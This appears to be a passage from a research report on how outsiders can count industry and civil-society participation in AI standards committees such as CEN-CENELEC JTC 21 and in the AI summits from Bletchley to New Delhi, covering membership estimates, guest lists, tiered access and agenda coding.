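Campaigners who count oil executives at a climate conference start from a public list of everyone with a badge. Some technical standards bodies publish equally complete lists, and economists have worked with them since at least 2001. The committees that write AI standards publish nothing similar, so anyone counting their members must first identify them.

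### Bodies that publish attendance

Much of the research concerns 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional organisations that writes the standards for mobile phone networks, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the protocols that internet traffic relies on. Researchers have also used lists from IEEE, an engineers' association whose committees write the standards for Wi-Fi and other wireless links.

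Standards bodies often have a practical reason to record attendance. In 3GPP's working groups, member organisations earn the right to vote by attending, and a voting list that 3GPP (2018) posted for one group shows which of six recent meetings each member attended. At IEEE, people who refuse to declare an affiliation get no credit for attending and can lose their vote, according to the *Registration List* of IEEE 802.16, a committee on wireless broadband. The UN climate secretariat has no comparable penalty for a delegate who writes "Guest". The IETF, which has no formal membership, is also relaxed about affiliations. The public list in the proceedings of its 119th meeting has 1,258 names, but four of the first thirteen people gave no organisation.

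Turning such lists into shares takes a lot of cleaning. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, collected the reports of 825 working group meetings held between 2005 and 2014 and extracted 93,327 attendance records. Working groups changed the format of their reports every year or two, so the researchers had to check by hand whether a new label meant something new. They also merged subsidiaries into parent companies. Vodafone, for example, appeared on 3GPP's membership lists under at least six names and would otherwise look like several smaller participants. They began in 2005 because fewer than a fifth of the earlier entries include an affiliation. Gupta and Roberts worked for Qualcomm, one of the most active companies in 3GPP, but the underlying files are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

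Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, assembled 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, covering 43,209 people over two decades or more. They assigned each person to the most likely primary employer, using the person's email domain when the affiliation was missing. If someone listed both a company and a membership organisation, they chose the company. They classified the largest organisations by hand and most of the rest with text searches.

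For 2014 to 2017, the researchers found that 86% of attendees at 3GPP and 52% at the IETF came from companies. Universities supplied 14% of IETF attendees and almost none of 3GPP's. Twenty large companies, the most active across the bodies studied, accounted for 52% of 3GPP's attendees and 20% of the IETF's. The IETF's company share is probably an underestimate, because the researchers could find no affiliation for about one in eight IETF records and could not classify some of the organisations they did find.

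Baron and Kanevskaia describe the mix at both bodies as fairly constant over time, though there has been some drift. Companies supplied nearly everyone at 3GPP in its early years and a somewhat smaller share later. Attendance has become concentrated in fewer organisations at the IETF and, since 2007, at IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi committee. The early 3GPP figures should be treated with caution because many of the old entries lack an affiliation.

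The IETF is a useful comparison for AI committees because anyone may take part and company employees still make up at least half the attendance. Engineers whose employers pay for their time will usually outnumber people without such support. A corporate majority on a standards committee is therefore ordinary, and by itself is little evidence that anyone has captured the committee. It is a separate question whether such a majority is acceptable when the standard concerns discrimination in hiring rather than the format of a data packet.

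These studies also use attendance records, which count each person once per meeting, so an engineer who comes to forty meetings counts forty times as much as a professor who comes once. A membership list counts both equally. Companies can more easily afford frequent travel, so the company share will usually be higher in attendance records than in a membership list for the same committee.

### How campaigners found 143 members of JTC 21

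JTC 21's member list is closed to outsiders and leaves out employers. The main outside attempt to supply this information is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels and helps with the counts at climate conferences. It asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and received no reply.

Researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of the term "JTC21" and recorded the people who had it on their profiles. They also added people whom someone else's post clearly described as taking part, even if those people had no profile. They found a few more in speaker biographies and similar pages. The search produced 143 names.

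Of the 143 people in the sample, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). The remaining 29 (20%) belonged to none of these groups.

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had a single person on the committee. Philips and the testing company DEKRA had two each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four current employees each, Amazon had two and Google had at least one. Together, these five technology giants had at least 15 people, about one in ten of everyone identified. The count supports a claim that companies and consultancies were a majority of the people found, but gives much less support to the report's subtitle, *How Big Tech sets its own AI standards*. For that claim, Corporate Europe Observatory relies on interviews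 and on who edits the texts.

The group says that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate. It also says there is "no reason to assume a bias in the self-reporting between individuals". That assumption matters most, because the 55% applies to the whole committee only if people from companies are as easy to find online as everyone else.

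### The committee's own questionnaire

Before publishing, Corporate Europe Observatory sent its figures to the European Commission and asked whether official ones existed. The Commission replied on 8 January 2025 that there were none yet, that more than 200 experts had registered, and that industry "still represents the majority of participants" (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). It added that there were clearly more people from civil society than on committees for other product safety laws.

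JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness then sent the experts a questionnaire on 14 March 2025. ETUC reported that the questions covered country, gender, past experience and the interest each expert represented. The results are on an online platform that requires a login. The main finding is public because the European Commission reported to the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

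Within a year, the Commission told a campaign group that industry was the majority and told the Ombudsman that the majority came from outside industry. It did not give the Ombudsman a response rate, the number of respondents or a breakdown of the "more than half". The January statement was no better documented, because the list officials could consult does not show employers.

### What 143 names out of 200 allow

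Both counts may be right, despite their apparent contradiction. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people on a committee of at least 200, so at least 57 members are missing from its sample. The share of companies and consultancies on the whole committee depends on who the missing members are.

If the committee has exactly 200 members, between 78 (39%) and 135 (67.5%) of them work for a company or a consultancy, depending on how many of the missing 57 do. For companies alone, the range is 54 (27%) to 111 (55.5%).

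| Who counts as industry | People identified | Share of the 143 | Lowest possible share of 200 | Highest possible share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 54 | 38% | 27% | 55.5% |
| Companies and consultancies | 78 | 55% | 39% | 67.5% |

Both ranges include 50%, so the LinkedIn search cannot establish which side has the majority. The Commission said the committee has "more than 200" members, and the ranges widen as that number rises. With 250 members, companies and consultancies could make up from 31% to 74%.

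The ranges also assume that all 143 people belong on the list. Someone who sits only on a national mirror committee could fairly write "JTC 21" on a profile, and someone who left two years ago may not have deleted it. If 14 of the 78 people from companies and consultancies were not members, the lower limit for a committee of 200 would fall from 39% to 32%.

These limits assume that the missing members are all of one kind, which is unlikely, but they can still be used to test the questionnaire's finding. For companies and consultancies to be a minority of the 200 members, they can have at most 99, so at most 21 of the missing 57 could come from them. That is 37%, compared with 55% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. That gap would mean the LinkedIn search found industry people much more readily than others, which is possible but a lot to assume.

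If consultancies do not count as industry, however, as many as 45 of the missing 57 could work for companies and the questionnaire's finding would still hold. The two results are then fairly easy to reconcile, so the classification of consultants needs closer examination.

### Consultants and "independents"

Corporate Europe Observatory sorted people by where they worked. In the questionnaire, experts stated which interest they represented, and according to the Commission, one of the options was "independent". A self-employed consultant could reasonably choose that option, but would be counted among the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn count, and so as part of the 55%.

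The result depends heavily on how consultants are classified. If all 24 are counted as not working for companies, they join 23 academics and 13 people from civil society to make 60 of the 143 people in the sample, or 42%. Adding just 12 of the 29 people outside the four groups, such as civil servants, would then produce a majority that does not work for companies. The people Corporate Europe Observatory found could therefore have produced the questionnaire's headline result even if everyone answered truthfully.

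Consultants might be counted as industry because their clients may include the companies whose products the standard will cover, and they need not disclose who those clients are. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which both have several people on the committee, also sell services to businesses. But a consultancy's interests may differ from a software maker's. A firm that earns fees by helping others comply may benefit from a demanding standard. A count of "industry" members that combines consultants and software companies therefore doesn't show that they want the same thing.

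Former employees pose a similar problem. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions six former long-time IBM employees and two people who had recently left Huawei, but its note on method does not explain how it classified them. The distinction between current and former employees is also easily lost in retelling. Corporate Europe Observatory found at least one current and two recent Google employees, which Kroet's Euronews article, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, gave as at least three members from Google.

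Small firms are also hard to classify. Small Business Standards, one of the four organisations with EU funding to take part, may send an expert who runs a software company. That person counts as industry by employer, but represents a group that EU law regards as needing help against large companies. The Commission did not say whether its "more than half" included such experts.

### Who answers and who advertises

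People who care about diversity are probably more likely to answer a diversity survey from a task group on inclusiveness. The effect need not be large to reverse a majority. In a hypothetical committee with 110 members from industry and 90 others, if 40% of the industry members and 60% of the others reply, there are 44 replies from industry and 54 from the others. The others then make up 45% of the committee but 55% of the replies. Without the response rate for JTC 21, outsiders cannot tell whether something like this happened there.

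The LinkedIn search has the opposite weakness. Consultants gain from advertising a seat on the committee writing the rules, because potential clients will see it. Officials in market surveillance authorities have little to gain and may prefer not to attract lobbyists. Some companies encourage staff to publicise their standards work, while others prefer that they don't. Corporate Europe Observatory's assumption that its sample is unbiased is therefore doubtful, and the sample probably includes too many consultants.

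The two exercises may also have covered different people at different times. The Commission describes the questionnaire as a survey of the working groups, where experts draft the texts. The LinkedIn search picked up anyone linked to the committee, including national delegates who attend only the plenary meetings. ETUC also reported rising plenary attendance, from more than 100 people in February 2024, in person or online, to over 160 in May 2025. Some attendees were observers, so this is only a rough sign of growth in membership.

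On balance, the evidence suggests that company employees were the largest single group in JTC 21, but probably not a majority if consultants are not counted with them. CEN and CENELEC could settle most of the dispute by publishing the questionnaire's totals and response rate, without identifying anyone.

### National committees that publish their members

A few national mirror committees publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands. The table combines its figures with the industry percentages Kroet reported for France and Britain.

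| National AI committee | Members listed | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (AFNOR) | Not given | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| Britain (BSI) | 89 | 50% | About 20% | 2 people (2%) |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Not given |

These figures come from published lists rather than people's online descriptions of themselves, so they are more reliable than the count for JTC 21. Industry's majority on the British committee is thin, though. Corporate Europe Observatory says industry makes up over half of the committee, while Kroet gives 50%. The committee has 89 members, so the smallest possible majority is 45, or 50.6%.

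Civil society made up 9% of the JTC 21 members found through LinkedIn, but its share of the French and British committees is much smaller. Non-voting organisations such as ANEC and ETUC can send experts straight to JTC 21, which raises the share there. Counting only the European committee would therefore overstate civil society's strength on the national committees, where countries decide how to vote.

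Rosters from three countries are a small sample of the 34 national bodies in CEN, and the countries that publish lists may not be typical. Corporate Europe Observatory gives no figures for Germany, whose vote is among the most heavily weighted. Britain is also unusual because it belongs to CEN but not to the European Economic Area. When members vote on whether to accept the Commission's requests, CEN now counts the votes twice, once with all members and once with EEA members only.

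The lists also make a single company's reach hard to see, because a multinational with offices in several countries can join the national body in each. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM all have people on both the French and the British committees. The Dutch list has more separate branches of Philips than civil society organisations. Researchers who work on 3GPP would merge those branches into one parent company, and someone with several national rosters could do the same and count each company's seats across Europe. Counting seats has a precedent in Germany. Baron and colleagues note that Wakke and Blind (2012) measured a firm's participation by the number of seats it held in the national standards body, DIN.

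A seat on a national committee may involve very little work. An officer on one such committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the subject and at most five write the standards. If that is typical, a list of 89 names could have a very different composition from the group doing the work.

### Official reports on who takes part

EU law requires CEN to report every year on how well smaller companies, consumers, environmental groups and workers take part. CEN asked each national body whether these groups have a place at "policy level", meaning on boards and councils, and its report (CEN, 2025) mostly gives the answers as yes or no rather than as numbers of representatives. For example, it reports that smaller companies have such a place in 30 of 34 national bodies (88.2%).

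A yes of this kind is very weak evidence of who sits on an individual committee. AFNOR and BSI both answered yes for consumers, environmental groups and social stakeholders. Yet in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, civil society held 4% of the seats on the French AI committee and two of the 89 on the British one. BSI supports a network of 50 consumer representatives with digital trust among its priorities, but these volunteers have several hundred other subjects to cover.

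CEN's report also counts the technical bodies that each of the four EU-funded organisations had access to and joined "when relevant". The environmental coalition ECOS had 236 and ETUC had 58. But ETUC is more active than ECOS in JTC 21, so these totals are a poor guide to who does the work on AI.

Cost explains part of the gap. The Bulgarian standards body reports that the country's best-known consumer organisation turned down membership because it could not afford to take part. ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, has used a grant from a charitable fund to try to help. In early 2025 it set up an AI task force with nine members from eight countries, including Bulgaria, Germany and the Netherlands, and it is preparing them to join their national committees. ETUC's newsletter describes this as work in progress. If the Dutch effort has since succeeded, the Dutch figures above may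 be out of date.

### The international committee

There is much less evidence about the membership of SC 42, the international AI committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports that 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part in SC 42's parent committee. These totals cover every subject from programming languages to biometrics and are not broken down by employer.

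The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory found on who sits on ISO committees come from a 2004 study. In that study, industry was "clearly the largest stakeholder group", and industry and consultants together made up half of the participants. Fewer than one in ten were academics or researchers, and 3% came from non-governmental organisations. The study covered ISO standards in general, thirteen years before SC 42 existed, so it is weak evidence about who sits on an AI committee.

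The figure also doesn't support Corporate Europe Observatory's argument that large industry is even more dominant internationally than in Europe. Half of the participants is slightly less than the 55% the group found in JTC 21, and the 2004 categories do not separate large companies from small ones. The argument depends on the group's interviews, in which people who knew both committees described SC 42 as almost entirely Big Tech. They may well be right, but they are a handful of unnamed people, and some were frustrated with the way SC 42's texts shaped their own work.

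National rosters give partial evidence of who sits on SC 42. Where a country uses one mirror committee for both SC 42 and JTC 21, as Luxembourg does, its list shows who is available to go to SC 42. Three European rosters would still leave out the United States and China. The American position comes from a group within INCITS, the national committee for information technology standards, which companies join in their own name. Baron and colleagues cite Ranganathan and Rosenkopf (2014), who went beyond membership and collected firms' votes on 242 INCITS ballots. Similar data for its AI group would link named companies to American positions in SC 42. The international votes cannot do this because they are recorded by country.

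ISO publishes which outside organisations have a formal link to each committee. ETUC has category A liaison with SC 42, one of twelve such links listed in ISO's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)*. This status lets ETUC receive documents and send experts to working groups, but not vote.

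## Reading the guest lists and programmes of AI summits

The attendance data that outsiders can get for an AI summit depends on the host. Britain and South Korea named the organisations that took part in the first two summits. Most of the available figures for the larger summits in Paris and New Delhi are totals, which researchers can't break down by sector.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who helped plan the first summit, said a month beforehand that about 100 people would come, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. He attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Unlike at a climate COP, the host chose the guests, so the guest list shows whom the British government wanted to attend.

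The UK government published that list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the day before the summit opened. It lists 120 organisations under four headings, but no individuals. The table gives the government's grouping and a recount under two rules that readers can apply themselves.

| Sector | As published | Recounted |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 43 (37%) |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 (33%) | 37 (32%) |
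| Governments, without the host | 27 (23%) | 27 (23%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 8 (7%) |
| Total | 120 | 115 |

One rule merges entries with the same parent, so Google DeepMind is counted with Google, Cohere's research arm is counted with Cohere, three Oxford entries become one, and two Stanford entries become one. The other rule moves organisations listed under a heading that doesn't fit them. Eleuther AI (a non-profit research group), Apollo Research (which tests models for dangerous behaviour) and the Omidyar Group (the philanthropic network of eBay's founder) move from industry to civil society. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi laboratory that later signed commitments as a company, moves from civil society to industry, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights moves to the multilateral bodies. Lobby groups such as techUK stay under industry.

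Industry's share is about a third however the doubtful cases are counted, whereas the JTC 21 result depended on how consultants were classified. A separate count, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), found that 34 of the 40 industry entries were technology companies and that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States.

The heading "academia and civil society" is less informative. Of its 46 entries, 25 are universities, academies or research institutes. The other 21 range from the RAND Corporation to the Algorithmic Justice League and include no trade unions. More than 100 civil society groups and unions signed an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

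### The smaller room on the second day

On the first day of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, people from every sector sat in roundtables together. On the second, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened a "small group of governments, companies and experts", as the UK government's programme put it. The resulting statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is the best public guide to who was in the group. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies that develop large AI models.

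A quarter of the industry entries on the guest list and a third of the guest governments reached the inner session. The statement lists nobody from the 46 academic and civil society organisations, so a count based on it alone would wrongly put civil society at zero. Civil society representatives met the leaders and developers that day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). One of them was Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology firms. In her speech, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room".

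Sunak planned two sessions for the second day, the first for senior representatives of governments and bodies such as the UN (Ebrahimi, 2023, *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit*). China is on the guest list, but the organisers invited it only to the ministerial part, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The inner session also produced the summit's most concrete result, a plan in which governments would build their own capacity to test AI models and the companies agreed to let outsiders test the next versions of theirs. The companies whose models would be tested made up nearly half of the named parties to the plan. They may have softened it, or they may have been there because no testing plan could work without them, and the record fits both explanations.

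### Seoul, May 2024

The list for the second summit, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is much shorter. It has 20 governments (including the two hosts, South Korea and Britain), three multilateral organisations, nine academic and civil society bodies, and 18 industry entries. Excluding governments and multilateral bodies, industry's share of organisations rose from 47% at Bletchley (40 of 86) to 67% in Seoul (18 of 27). Part of the rise comes from the Technology Innovation Institute's reclassification from academia to industry. Counting it as academic in Seoul lowers industry's share there to 63%.

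Companies' share of the guest list rose between the two summits, although fewer of them came to Seoul. The hosts of Seoul, which CSIS described as a "mini summit", cut industry entries by 55% and academic and civil society entries by 80%.

Sources differ on how many governments took part. The published list has 20. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) gives 28, the same as at Bletchley, and the UK government's programme mentions 30 countries contributing to an international safety report. These may be counts of the governments that attended, were invited and backed the report, respectively.

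The leaders met by video link. Seoul's presidential office said it had invited the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, the UN, the EU and five companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Samsung), according to Michigan Public (2024). The Prime Minister of Canada described a similar group, and neither list included a civil society organisation. The ten countries and the EU that backed the Bletchley testing statement also backed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), although the wider guest list had shrunk by more than half in six months.

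### Company commitments as a record

The Seoul summit also produced lists of signatories. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to assess severe risks from their models and publish how they do it. The UK government named them in a press release. Fourteen of them also appear on the summit's participant list, but Inflection AI and the Chinese firm Zhipu do not. Four of the 18 industry participants, including Tencent and LG AI Research, did not sign.

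At a side event, 14 companies signed a different text, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, on subjects such as diversity and inclusion. The Korea Times (2024) lists the signatories. Eight of them had also signed the safety commitments, so the two texts have 30 signatures from 22 companies.

Signing a commitment counts as activity, not just presence, but it is only a promise about the company's own conduct. MLex (2025) reported that four more firms, including Nvidia and two from China, joined the safety commitments in February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety policy by December 2025. Counting signatories to measure what the summit achieved would have overstated it by two-thirds.

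The form of the commitments may be better evidence of corporate influence than the names of the participants. The British chair's summary of the Bletchley summit reports that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course, but it doesn't name those participants. Six months later, the companies made another voluntary commitment.

### Paris, February 2025

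France spread the preparation over many more people. President Macron appointed Anne Bouverot as special envoy. Under her, five thematic envoys worked with international contact groups to draft common results. According to a planning note in the EU Council's document register, a steering committee of people from governments, business, academia and civil society received regular updates. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports 700 people in the working groups and 800 organisations consulted.

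These groups shaped the results before the Paris summit, so a researcher would learn more from their rosters, sorted by employer, than from the attendee list. About 1,500 leaders from business, civil society and academia attended, from more than 100 countries, according to MLex.

Participants in the Paris summit attended different events. On 10 February there was a forum for every sector in the Grand Palais. The next day, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, heads of state held their plenary while more than 100 side events took place elsewhere, including a Business Day at the start-up campus Station F. MLex reported that the leaders met behind closed doors and that Macron entertained the large technology companies and the European ones separately. Narendra Modi, whose government was co-hosting the summit, was not on the list for hospitality at the Élysée, the presidential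 palace. A count of industry participants gives the same weight to a start-up founder at Station F as to a chief executive who dined with the president.

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes what seemed like two summits, one for investors and companies looking for business and another for everybody else. If so, a large industry presence in Paris could have had little to do with the final statement, because many of those people had come to sell things, as some do at climate COPs.

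### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was larger again, with more than 500,000 visitors by Oneindia's account. Most of them presumably came for the expo, which ran beside the meetings from 16 to 21 February and had 13 pavilions for countries and regions, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026). Before the event, Lokmat Times' *'India-AI Impact Summit' to focus on 7 Chakras* reported that organisers expected 15 to 20 heads of government, more than 50 ministers and over 40 company chiefs. Applying the badge method to the total would give 40 chief executives among 500,000 visitors, or one in 12,500, which is a useless measure of corporate presence.

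Seven working groups prepared the themes. India chaired all of them, with co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. The chairs of those groups matter more to a study of agenda influence than the expo attendees do.

A country's endorsement of the final declaration does not necessarily mean it had much presence at the summit. China endorsed the declaration, but *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who described Chinese participation as "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year. The number of endorsers has also changed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Comparisons of summits by number of endorsers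 should therefore give the date of each count.

### Counting by tier

The Carnegie report says that "participation and influence" expanded, citing growth from 27 countries in 2023 to more than 100 in 2025. Participation certainly grew, but whether the added countries gained influence depends on which meetings they attended, and the published records contain little information about that.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* offers a better measure, grading countries by whether they can shape the agenda, take part in negotiations, affect the outcome, and draft or sign the documents. The same criteria work for companies and charities. A researcher would list each session that had its own admission rule, record what participants could do there (listen, speak, see a draft, sign), and calculate each sector's share of participants separately for each session. Combining the sessions would count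 the best-connected people several times and also hide them among the other attendees.

| Summit | Widest tier | Working or ministerial tier | Leaders' tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | About 150 people from 120 invited organisations | Roundtables with the same guests | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies named; at least one civil society speaker |
| Seoul | Side forum, no total found | Ministers' session; 50 organisations on the summit list | Ten countries, the EU, the UN and at least five companies |
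| Paris | About 1,500 leaders; over 100 side events | 700 people in working groups | Closed plenary; separate hospitality for technology firms |
| New Delhi | Over 500,000 visitors | Seven working groups | 15–20 heads of government and over 40 company chiefs expected |

Attendance rose sharply (first column), while the groups in the last column stayed small and consisted almost entirely of company chiefs. Only the Bletchley records include enough names to calculate a sector's share of the leaders' tier, and even there the civil society figure is a minimum.

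### The EU's Code of Practice

The best documented case of tiered access is the drafting of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which came out of working groups organised by the Commission's AI Office. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reconstructed the process from interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers.

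More than 1,000 parties expressed interest, and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Model developers also received invitations to dedicated workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American firms made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, so it had just over 30 names, or roughly 8% of the approved organisations.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. That was true of the overall head count, but no one outweighed developers in the room where they could argue with the chairs directly.

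Everyone else took part in working group meetings and crowded plenaries, mostly as an audience. Participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted them up or down, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could react with emojis but had no chat and could not unmute themselves. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. One participant said only minor changes were still possible by then.

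Even insiders had no full list of participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for one and did not get it, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Another argument for it is that the chairs needed technical information that only the developers had, and a voluntary code is of little use if the developers refuse to sign it. But the need for signatures gives the companies bargaining power whatever their access. One civil society representative thought the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign".

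The study goes further than most counts because it compares drafts with what companies asked for. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the risks every provider must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. The copyright provisions also softened, with duties becoming "reasonable efforts". The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or worked from a common text, but weaker evidence that their papers caused the change. The US government was pressing the Commission over the Code at about the same time, and the Commission had its own programme of cutting regulation. The study appeared while the chairs were still working on the final version, so it covers changes only up to the third draft.

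A tally of participants would also miss the three outside contractors (Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies) that the AI Office hired to run the process. Sources said the contractors also reviewed or summarised the written comments that went to the drafters. Wavestone had recently won a Microsoft partner award, and the policy centre had Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

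The Commission did not answer the investigators' questions before publication. In June 2025 the two groups said the Commission had still not responded to their concerns about conflicts of interest, and they took the matter to the European Ombudsman (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

### Coding agendas by topic

Access shows who could speak. To find out who set the subject, a researcher can code the summits' programmes and declarations by topic. The researcher usually chooses a unit (such as a programme item or a paragraph of a declaration), defines each topic, has two people code everything separately, and reports how often they agree.

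A crude version counts an item as "safety" if its title, or the heading above it, contains a word such as "risk", "safe" or "trust".

| Summit | Items coded | Items on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Eight roundtables and a panel | 8 of 9 |
| Seoul | Leaders' session and two ministers' sessions | 1 or 2 of 3 |
| Paris | Five themes | 1 of 5 |
| New Delhi | Seven themes | 1 of 7 |

The Seoul entry shows why the coding rules need to be written down. The leaders' session was titled "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", where "safety" appears only in the name of the previous event. A coder who reads the title literally would count it as a safety session, though a sensible coder probably wouldn't. The units also differ in length, since a Bletchley roundtable lasted part of a day and an Indian working group ran for far longer. Titles can also leave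 out what a session covered, as with Seoul's session on "sustainability and resilience", which covered job losses, misinformation and bias. Many people would call those safety issues.

Still, safety fairly clearly went from nearly the whole programme to one theme among several, mostly by the Paris summit. The declarations suggest the same shift. The Paris declaration, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. The Indian one, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), opens with "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

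These topics can then be compared with what participants had asked for, much as studies of preference attainment do with final texts. On the first day at Bletchley, civil society attendees published the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) through the Center for Democracy and Technology. It called for regulation of established harms, such as those from software that sets workers' pay or decides who gets benefits. One of the programme's eight roundtables covered AI's effects on society. The British government had heard similar concerns at events around the country and published a summary of them. However, it held these events after announcing the summit's five objectives on 4 September, so they could add subjects to the discussion but came too late to determine the main one.

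Civil society organisations did not share a single position on the summits, so researchers should code positions by organisation, and do the same for companies. CSIS found that many organisations that had been enthusiastic about Bletchley were extremely disappointed by Paris, because leaders there talked about speeding up AI rather than about its growing dangers. Kak, however, had criticised Bletchley for neglecting the power of a few companies. A union worried about pay-setting software might have found the Paris theme on the future of work closer to its concerns than anything in the 2023 programme.

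### Did companies or hosts choose the theme?

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) attributes the move from safety to "action" to technological, commercial and political forces. According to the paper, the move became fixed at the Paris summit, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. The topic counts are consistent with that account, but they are equally consistent with each host picking the theme it liked.

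The dates suggest that the hosts themselves broadened the summits' agendas. South Korean officials announced in May 2024 that they had added innovation and inclusivity to theirs. The same month, French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. This was nine months before Vance's speech and six months before the election that put him in office, so the new American administration cannot have caused the French plan, though it may have affected the tone of the event.

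A second comparison is between Bletchley and a ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 member governments, which India hosted a few weeks later, in December 2023. *AI Safety* (2024), an essay critical of the safety agenda, describes the meeting's declaration as more favourable to innovation than Bletchley's. The commercial climate had barely changed in between, so the difference may reflect the change of host, although the governments taking part also differed.

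Hosts also use the summits to promote plans they already have. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that, before the Paris summit, Bouverot called for a €500 million fund for public interest AI, a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries, and a world AI organisation. France's national AI commission had already recommended all three.

None of this rules out corporate influence. A firm that wants a summit about investment does best to persuade the host early, and if it succeeds, the focus will look like the host's own choice. But governments that see AI as a source of growth may choose that focus without any lobbying. Further coding of the programmes will not separate these possibilities, because there have been only four summits and the lead host has changed each time, so any difference between two summits could come from the host, the year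 or the lobbying. Records of who met the organisers before the themes were public would help more. These would cover the months before 4 September 2023 for Britain and the period before May 2024 for France, including the membership of France's national commission and the evidence it took.

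## Tracing who writes and amends the drafts

Nobody publishes a list of who proposed or removed each sentence of a summit declaration. The IETF and 3GPP, which set internet and mobile phone standards and publish their attendance records, come close to doing this for their own texts. They post drafts and proposed changes with the names of the people or companies behind them, so researchers can count contributions as well as attendance.

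### What the two bodies publish

At the IETF, anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a proposed text with named authors. If a working group adopts the draft, the group revises it, and it may eventually become an RFC, the IETF's name for a finished document. The IETF counted 3,274 drafts from 3,112 authors in 2025, and published 208 RFCs that year. A public database, the Datatracker, keeps each version of a draft with its date and its authors' email addresses, employers and countries. Most of the debate about drafts is also public. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) puts the mail archive at about 3 million messages from almost 1,400 mailing lists.

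In 3GPP, member organisations submit papers, called contributions, before each working group meeting. Once a specification is about 80% complete, the working group's parent group can approve it, and after that members can alter it only through a change request. According to *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (2025), a change request contains a cover sheet, the proposer's reasons, and the affected clauses with the new wording in tracked changes. The proposer also assigns it a category, such as a correction, a new feature, a change to an existing feature or an editorial fix. 3GPP records the outcome of each request that reaches a plenary meeting.

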